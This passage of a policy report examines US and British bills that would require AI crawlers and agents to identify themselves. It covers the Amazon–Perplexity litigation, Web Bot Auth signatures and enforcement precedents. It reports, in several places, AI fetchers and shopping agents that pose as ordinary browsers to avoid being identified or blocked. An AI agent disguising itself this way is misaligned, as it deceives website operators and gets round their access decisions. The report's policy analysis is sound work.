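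The burden clause would spare most academic work. Bailey and Vartanian mention disability advocates who checked more than a million websites for accessibility problems. Such a study can put very little load on each site, and the researchers could probably state their name and purpose without spoiling the results. Identifying themselves could spoil a study of discrimination, however, because a site can stop discriminating while it knows a researcher is checking.

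Researchers also fear retaliation. In EFF's *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026), Tori Noble writes that Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation on the site, and told them to withdraw what they had published. The episode supports her claim that sites punish their critics, but Facebook acted without a disclosure law, which suggests that hiding a bot's name gives limited protection to researchers who need an account.

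### Security researchers

If a security firm's scanner identified itself when checking whether a page was impersonating a bank, the criminals who built the page could show it a harmless one instead. The federal bill doesn't exclude criminals' websites from its protection, although their operators are unlikely to complain to the FTC.

Scans of legitimate sites carry more legal risk. A program that probes a newspaper's server for weaknesses can slow it down, and the newspaper may not be able to tell the probe from an attack. A duty to disclose seems reasonable in most of these cases, and some scanners lose nothing by identifying themselves. The US federal government, for example, offers free security scanning to organisations, which have good reason to welcome it.

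An exemption could cover bots that look for malware or fraud but exclude those that test a site's defences without permission. Section 1201, the ban on bypassing copyright protection, exempts security testing only if the owner authorises it, so copying that exemption would not help a firm that suspects the owner.

### Small search engines

A small search engine could easily comply with the New York bill by naming its crawler and declaring that it indexes pages, but publishers might then block it. Publishers admit Googlebot because they need the readers Google sends, but a newspaper would lose almost no readers by blocking a new search engine. Chen, Chen and Karray found that sites already refuse requests under an unknown bot's name more often than requests under a browser's. Many search engines now also write AI answers, and more sites would probably block a new one if it had to declare that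 it does so.

In a post that Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, EFF also warned that technical proposals at the IETF, the standards body, could close the web to startups "without the ability to pay for automated access". Damian Hinds, by contrast, expects the British bill to give honest bots better access.

The harm conditions should exclude ordinary indexing, which sends readers to the site. An exemption for indexing would be hard to write, because it would also benefit Google, whose search crawler many publishers consider their biggest problem. Legislators could restrict it to search engines below a certain size, or to crawlers whose operators use the pages only to produce links.

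### A general exemption

A bill could exempt undeclared bots used for reporting, research, preservation or security, provided that they don't noticeably burden the site and that nobody uses the pages they collect to build or run a commercial AI product. Basing the exemption on use rather than profession would avoid having to decide who counts as a journalist. The advertising industry's draft bill has a narrower exemption, for some non-commercial academic research.

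AI companies would try to qualify for the exemption, since they employ researchers and publish papers. A scraper could also fund a "research" collection and sell it later, so the ban on commercial AI use would have to apply to anyone who bought the pages. A site also couldn't tell from its logs whether an undeclared visitor was an exempt reporter or a scraper, so publishers would still have to detect bots by their behaviour, as they do now.

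A confidential register might reduce that problem. A newsroom could file its crawler's details with a regulator, which would reveal them to the website only if the crawler caused harm. Hinds's bill would apparently require operators to register, but its published title doesn't indicate whether entries could stay confidential.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court has treated disclosure rules very differently depending on who has to disclose and why:

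| Who had to disclose | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People asking to receive foreign political mail | *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) | Struck down |
| A lawyer advertising "no fee" cases, about costs clients might owe | *Zauderer* (1985) | Upheld |
| Authors of anonymous election leaflets | *McIntyre* (1995) | Struck down |
| Charities, to the state, about their major donors | *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) | Struck down |

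Bailey and Vartanian rely on *Lamont*, a case in which the Post Office held back mail it considered communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The court saw that many people would be afraid to ask. Bailey and Vartanian argue that requiring people to identify themselves before they can read public web pages burdens the same freedom to receive information.

The comparison is only partly apt, because in *Lamont* the government stood between a willing sender and a reader, and it singled out political material. A newspaper that wants to know who is crawling its site may be an unwilling sender, and the bot's operator would give its name to the newspaper, not to an official. The federal bill also applies regardless of what a website publishes. New York's bill is more vulnerable on this point, because it imposes the duty only on people who use bots to read the news.

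*Zauderer* is the most useful precedent for publishers. The court let the state require a factual statement in advertising because the statement reduced the risk of misleading customers. Publishers would argue that a bot's name is such a fact and that posing as Chrome is deceptive. But a web request is not an advertisement, and courts disagree about how far the case extends beyond advertising. The precedent fits a required list of purposes less well than a required name, especially in New York, where an operator would have to state every possible use of the content. Reporters would have to predict how they might use what they collect, which might reveal a story before publication.

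The law is unsettled on whether a bot's request is itself speech. Most of a request only tells the server which page to send. The user-agent string does contain words, and a law that dictates them literally compels a statement, but so do laws that require food labels. Opponents may not need to win this point, because the First Amendment also gives some protection to gathering information. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal trial judge in Washington thought the amendment plausibly covered scraping by researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination. The ruling came early in the case, which later ended on other grounds.

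The disguise clause also raises a First Amendment question because it punishes false statements rather than only requiring true ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but under the leading opinion the government can still punish lies told to obtain money or something else of value. That description fits a scraper that poses as Chrome to get articles it will sell fairly well, but it does not fit The Markup's crawlers, which posed as Firefox to check a shop's search results.

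A court could therefore uphold a disclosure law for commercial scrapers but bar a state from applying it to a reporter. Reporters would then have to establish their rights case by case, at their own expense, which is a good reason to put an exemption in the bill. No court has considered either bill on these grounds, and as far as is known, neither had become law by early December.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

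The disclosure question is different for AI agents because the person who sends one may be an ordinary shopper. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can search Amazon's shop and buy things through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the shop, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

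Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant in November 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of the site. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. Users had given their permission, but Chesney thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission too. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court put the order on hold eight days later.

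On 4 August, the day after EFF announced the letter to Hochul, the appeals court cancelled the order. According to EFF, which had supported Perplexity in the case, the court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The anti-hacking law punishes unauthorised access, so Amazon was unlikely to win against a company that had not accessed its computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that the order "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

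In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) goes further than the ruling by concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The court decided only that Amazon would probably lose its claims under two anti-hacking laws and, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. The ruling also did not stop websites from blocking agents by technical means or suing under other laws. But it weakens a law that publishers might have used against agents, which gives them another reason to ask for a new one.

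The case is still in the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). This appears to be the latest major step.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, though it says the agent can't see users' passwords. Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse anyway. That would be harder for a newspaper that has fewer engineers and whose readers mostly don't log in.

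### Whether a user's agent must declare itself

Amazon argues applications that buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and accept each business's decision on whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal openly with restaurants. Amazon also told the court that, to protect customers, it needs to know which agents are using its shop, according to an extract from its complaint on the blog Educated Guesswork.

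Publishers have a similar complaint. Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking, argues that a website can't tell whether an agent is fetching an article for one person's private report or to train a model that millions of people will use. If the agent had to identify itself, the site could at least distinguish it from human readers, but would still have to trust its stated purpose.

Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. By this reasoning, software may open any page its user may open, and it needn't disclose that it is acting for someone, just as a friend doing someone's shopping needn't. Digital Watch adds that critics suspect Amazon of protecting its own assistant, Rufus, from competition.

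The privacy objection is weaker for agents than for reporters' crawlers. An agent could send "ShoppingAgent/1.0; acting for a user", which reveals the product but not the customer, and Amazon already knows the customer's name because the customer is logged in. The more serious problem is that a disclosure duty would let a website decide which software its visitors may use. Amazon had told Perplexity that its products were unwelcome, so identifying the assistant would have helped Amazon block it.

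Publishers may want the law so that they can block agents that read articles for people, since those agents never look at the advertisements. But websites could also block an agent that a blind reader uses to get through a badly designed page. EFF warns that identification standards could give website operators a veto over accessibility tools. A bill could exempt software that only presents a page to the person who asked for it, but the makers of AI summaries would say that their products do that. Limiting the exemption to software on the user's own device would also be difficult, because Comet's assistant depends partly on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

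The appeals court's reasoning could also complicate the disclosure bills. If the customer is the one using the agent, a court might decide that the customer has to disclose. EFF welcomed the ruling partly because Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law could have made users criminals. It would be equally misguided to impose a $53,000 penalty on a shopper who had never seen a user-agent string. The federal disguise clause probably applies to the maker, which chooses what the software sends, but legislators could remove the doubt by putting the duty on companies that distribute agents.

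### Positions of technology companies

NetChoice, a technology trade association, is the clearest industry opponent of the New York bill. In a letter to legislators, it says it shares the goal of supporting journalism but asks them to consult the industry and return with a new text in the next session. It predicts that the $15,000 daily penalties would drive technology jobs out of the state and hurt small firms most. It offers no figures, and companies could not avoid the penalties by moving jobs out of New York, because the penalties would apply wherever they hire. NetChoice notes that the letter does not necessarily represent the views of all its members.

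None of the largest AI developers appears to have taken a public position on either American bill by early December, but their conduct gives some indication of their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic already name their main bots, so they would have comparatively little to change. Perplexity refused to label its shopping assistant, and in tests that autumn xAI's fetcher identified itself as a browser. Amazon, which also develops AI models, has argued in court for a rule on agents close to the one the publishers want.

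Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity in the appeal. The brief concerned the anti-hacking law, so joining it does not commit them to opposing a law requiring AI bots to identify themselves.

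## Whether a disclosure duty could be enforced

Suppose the House bill becomes law and a newspaper sends the FTC a log of 10,000 suspicious visits, all labeled as coming from Chrome. To win a case, the FTC would have to show that a bot made the visits, find out who ran it, prove that the operator hid or misstated something, and get that operator before a court that could make it pay. The hardest step would vary by operator.

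### From a server log to a defendant

It takes less evidence to block a bot than to sue over one. A newspaper can reasonably block a visitor that opens every article in its archive in order, and if it is wrong, it loses one reader. In court, the FTC would only have to show that the visitor was more likely than not a bot, but a score that a security firm calculated by a secret method might not persuade a judge.

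Tracing the operator is harder. TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) says scraping companies use residential proxy networks, which send requests through the internet connections of real homes. If the FTC asked a broadband company who was using one of these IP addresses, it might get the name of a family whose phone app was relaying the traffic without their knowledge. The FTC would then have to identify the app, the proxy company behind it and that company's customer, and any of them might have deleted the records. Publishers could use New York's subpoena to begin this tracing, and Martinez and colleagues expect it to affect proxy providers as well as internet access companies.

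An investigator can also start by testing a scraping service. The FTC could put up a test page, pay a service to copy it and see what name the bot gave, much as TollBit did. Because the FTC would already know which service it had paid, the test could show that the service disguises its bots, but not that it took the newspaper's 10,000 articles. For chatbots, the FTC could use the researchers' method of planting details that only one visitor sees.

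A false statement of purpose wouldn't show up in the newspaper's logs, so the FTC would need the company's internal records or an employee willing to talk. It could at least demand documents, because the House bill gives it the same powers it has under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The bill also leaves state attorneys general free to use their own investigative powers.

| Operator | Hardest step | Reason |
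|---|---|---|
| Large AI developer | Proving a false purpose | It has American offices and assets, but only its own records show how it used the pages |
| Third-party scraper | Tracing a particular visit | Its requests come through other people's connections |
| Operator abroad | Reaching the defendant | It can ignore an American court if it has nothing in the United States to lose |

The FTC can ask foreign agencies for help, but courts generally won't collect another government's penalties. They are more willing to enforce compensation awarded to a private company. In 2008 Facebook won $873 million from a Montreal spammer, Adam Guerbuez, under the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email. A Quebec court later enforced the judgment, but Guerbuez had filed for bankruptcy. Neither American disclosure bill would let a publisher bring such a case.

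Britain would have the same difficulty with operators abroad. Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons thinks technical standards and international cooperation would need to develop alongside a British duty. Work on the standards is further along than work on cooperation.

### How signed requests work

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for a bot to prove which operator's key it holds. The protocol is usually called Web Bot Auth. It relies on a pair of linked keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. For ExampleBot it would work like this:

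1. Example AI creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a standard location on its own website.
2. ExampleBot adds three lines to each request. One says where to find the public key, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one contains the signature.
3. The newspaper's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server can admit, limit, charge or refuse the bot under that web address.

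A simplified request might look like this:

```
Page:             /politics/budget-vote
User-Agent:       ExampleBot/1.0; operated by Example AI
Signature-Agent:  bots.example.com
Signature-Input:  covers site name and page; expires in 5 minutes
Signature:        k3Jx9vTz...Qa==
```

An impostor can copy ExampleBot's name but can't sign a new request without the private key. It could reuse an intercepted signature, but only until the signature expires and only for what the signature covers. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. If the signature covers only the site's name, the impostor could use it to request any page on that site.

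Unlike the IP and DNS checks that sites use now, the signature does not depend on where the request comes from, so Example AI could change cloud providers without sending every newspaper a new list of addresses.

### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature links a request to a web address, which may not identify a company. If the address belongs to Google, the newspaper knows whom to contact. But a scraper's operator could register an unfamiliar domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly as PageTool. Meunier and Major write that a signature reveals "nothing about who operates the Agent", and that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise their bots.

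A bot that poses as Chrome doesn't sign its requests. A newspaper can't treat the missing signature as suspicious, because its readers' browsers don't sign either, and refusing every unsigned request would lock out nearly all of them. A similar system works more easily for email, where the sending company signs each message. Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024, and they can reject mail that fails because ordinary people's mail providers can sign too.

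The protocol also can't prove what an operator will do with an article. ExampleBot could add a line saying "search indexing only" and include it in the signature. The newspaper would know that the holder of Example AI's key had made the statement and that nobody had altered it on the way. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard card on which operators describe their identity and purpose, but the operators would fill in the cards themselves. A signed promise would still be useful to a regulator, since Example AI could hardly deny having made it, but the regulator would have to find out separately whether Example AI kept it.

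Signing requests cryptographically might not satisfy the House bill. Meunier and Major point out that an agent may send a browser's user-agent string so that pages display properly, and identify itself through its signature instead. Under a strict reading of the bill, which requires an accurate user-agent string, such an agent could still be a stealth bot. Legislators could avoid this by accepting either an accurate user-agent string or a signature.

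### Web Bot Auth in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF, a standards body, formed a working group for it on 23 October 2025, according to IETF's *WG Action* (2025). The group was due to submit its main specifications by the end of April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. On 1 September, the group was still on the first version of its own draft.

Some of the delay may come from disagreement about whether the web needs this. At a November 2025 meeting in Montreal, several engineers asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, and one, Kevin O'Connor, expected the overall effect to be negative, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). By July, the agenda gave equal time to a proposal for anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026). If that approach worked, it might answer some of the archivists' and researchers' objections, but publishers still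 wouldn't know whom to bill.

Companies have started using the drafts anyway. The security firm CHEQ lists Google, Shopify and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent among those that sign requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google is testing signatures with some AI agents and doesn't yet sign all of those agents' requests, so CHEQ overstates the case when it describes Google as signing for "its bots and crawlers". Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, DNS and user-agent strings.

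AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its firewall would verify bots' signatures and automatically allow verified AI agents. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, says it is working with OpenAI and Amazon on the protocol. Automatic admission gives honest operators a reason to sign that a legal duty alone wouldn't. Publishers that want to refuse training bots would have to change such a setting, or the firewall would admit the ones that sign.

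### The record of the ticket-bot law

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 is the nearest American precedent for having the FTC police disguised automation. It forbids people to get round the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. Enforcement has been sparse:

| Year | Defendants | Complaints |
|---|---|---:|
| 2021 | Three New York ticket brokers | 3 |
| 2025 | Key Investment Group; Live Nation and Ticketmaster | 2 |
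| 2026 | Elite Events; REPS & Company | 2 |

That makes seven known complaints in almost ten years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) treats the three from 2021 as a single enforcement action, which would reduce the count to five. The pace picked up after President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2025 to "rigorously enforce" the Act, as Alston & Bird (2025) note. The four later complaints came within about 14 months. At that rate, the FTC would need almost 12 years to sue the nearly 40 scraping companies in TollBit's index.

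The FTC doesn't have to sue every violator if its first cases deter the rest, but the ticket cases don't seem to have done that. According to the FTC, the three brokers accepted judgments of more than $31 million in 2021 but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more. The FTC says Elite Events nevertheless began buying tickets unlawfully in 2022. Its owners boasted about the operation in a television documentary. The company settled for a $10.7 million penalty, of which it will pay $300,000, or less than 3%, the FTC announced.

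The government alleges that REPS works on a far larger scale, and that it has bought 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million from high-demand shows (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). The case is new, and the government has yet to prove it.

These cases also take time. The FTC began investigating Key in December 2023, according to Pollstar's *Secondary Seller Sues FTC To Stop BOTS Act Enforcement* (2025), and sued 20 months later. Key says it never used bots. It has also challenged the case on constitutional grounds, and a judge refused to dismiss that challenge in April 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

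Scrapers would probably be harder to catch than ticket brokers. A broker needs accounts and payment cards, and must offer the tickets to the public. Investigators could count the 75 accounts that Elite used to buy 277 tickets to one Metallica concert. Someone who copies a free article needs no account, and may sell the copy privately to a company that never shows it to anyone.

Publishers have one advantage in that they want the law enforced, so a newspaper losing articles to a scraper has good reason to hand over its logs. Ticketmaster, by contrast, had noticed Key's thousands of accounts by 2018 but warned internally that tightening its controls could do serious economic harm, according to the FTC complaint that PYMNTS describes.

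### False email headers and undisclosed chatbots

The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since 2004, forbids false information in email headers, the lines that show where a message came from. A forged header resembles a false user-agent string because both misidentify the sender to the receiving computer. The FTC has brought dozens of cases under the Act, but many concern other rules, such as the duty to let people unsubscribe, and there doesn't appear to be a public count of the cases about headers.

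One of the largest penalties under CAN-SPAM was against Verkada, a Californian maker of security cameras, which agreed in 2024 to pay $2.95 million, mainly over marketing emails that didn't let recipients opt out properly. Verkada was easy to find and had money to pay. Anonymous spam has continued, and people rely on filters to keep most of it out of their inboxes.

Even so, spam investigators have a lead that publishers usually lack. An email advertising pills has to direct the reader to a seller, so an investigator can place an order and follow the payment. A scraper can copy a newspaper's articles without revealing where they are going.

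Since July 2019, California's bot disclosure law has made it illegal to use a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. There appears to be no public record of the state enforcing it. That could mean that companies comply, that the intent requirement makes cases difficult, or that nobody has made the law a priority. The law is a weak precedent either way, because it protects people talking to bots, not newspapers whose servers receive requests from bots.

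### Whether AI companies would answer for their scrapers

The best answer to the enforcement problem is a law that makes scrapers' customers liable for hidden bots. Such a law might work without catching many scrapers. A large AI company has lawyers, a reputation and assets that a court can seize, so it would probably insist that its suppliers' bots identify themselves, and an overseas scraper might comply to keep the contract.

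The House bill does so only in part. It covers anyone who causes a stealth bot "to be deployed", without defining the phrase. Its meaning would matter a great deal to Example AI:

| How Example AI gets the articles | Did it cause the bot's visit? |
|---|---|
| Pays a scraper to copy a particular newspaper | Almost certainly |
| Has its chatbot send a scraper an article's address when a user asks about it | Probably |
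| Subscribes to a feed for which the scraper chooses the sites | Arguable |
| Buys an archive that the scraper collected last year | Probably not |

TollBit cites a complaint by the chief executive of Strava, the exercise-tracking service, that an AI company routed its scraping through an aggregator to hide its identity. If that is what happened, the AI company would fall into one of the first two rows. But scrapers could respond to the law by collecting articles on their own initiative and selling them afterwards, as in the last two rows. Old articles would be good enough for training. To help answer questions about today's news, a scraper could copy the main newspapers every hour and let AI companies search its copies.

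The words "cause to be deployed" also appear only in the burden clause, so a case based on them would need proof of a likely burden. Example AI could still be liable under the disguise clause if it had told the scraper to pose as a person, but it could avoid giving that instruction and ask no questions. Ignorance would be less of an excuse under the burden clause, which doesn't require the customer to know that the bot was undeclared.

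Earlier laws deal with willful ignorance more directly. The BOTS Act also covers people who sell tickets they knew, or should have known, were obtained unlawfully. CAN-SPAM has a similar rule for a business that profits from emails with forged headers, should have known about them and took no reasonable steps to stop them. Adding a clause to the House bill to cover companies that buy content they should know came from stealth bots would close most of the gap. It would also make the bill much more controversial, since AI companies would have to investigate where their data came from, and a careful company might still miss a scraper two suppliers back.

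The Ticketmaster case suggests how a large company would respond. In September 2026 a judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face the FTC's claim that it enabled scalpers and profited from them (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Its owner, Live Nation, replied that the FTC was punishing it for what third parties had done (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). An AI company would surely say the same about its scrapers. But Ticketmaster is more closely involved than many data buyers, because the brokers bought their tickets through its service.

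### The cost to honest operators

TollBit argues that compliance would cost less than the proxies and disguises scrapers now pay for. But operators that obeyed the law would still lose access to some sites, while a scraper abroad could ignore it and continue as before. Gill Dennis worries that publishers would bear much of the burden, which is plausible because someone has to collect the evidence and publishers have the logs.

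OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to object, because they already bear much of this cost and would gain if the law made a rival such as xAI label its fetcher. The FTC could most easily pursue such a rival, since researchers have already shown how to link a chatbot to a disguised visit and the company is subject to American courts. Small operators that hide their bots' identities for harmless reasons would have more to lose and would find it harder to afford lawyers.

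The House bill would therefore probably change how well-known AI companies label their bots and what they ask of the scrapers they hire, but it would do much less about articles that a scraper has already collected and offers for sale.
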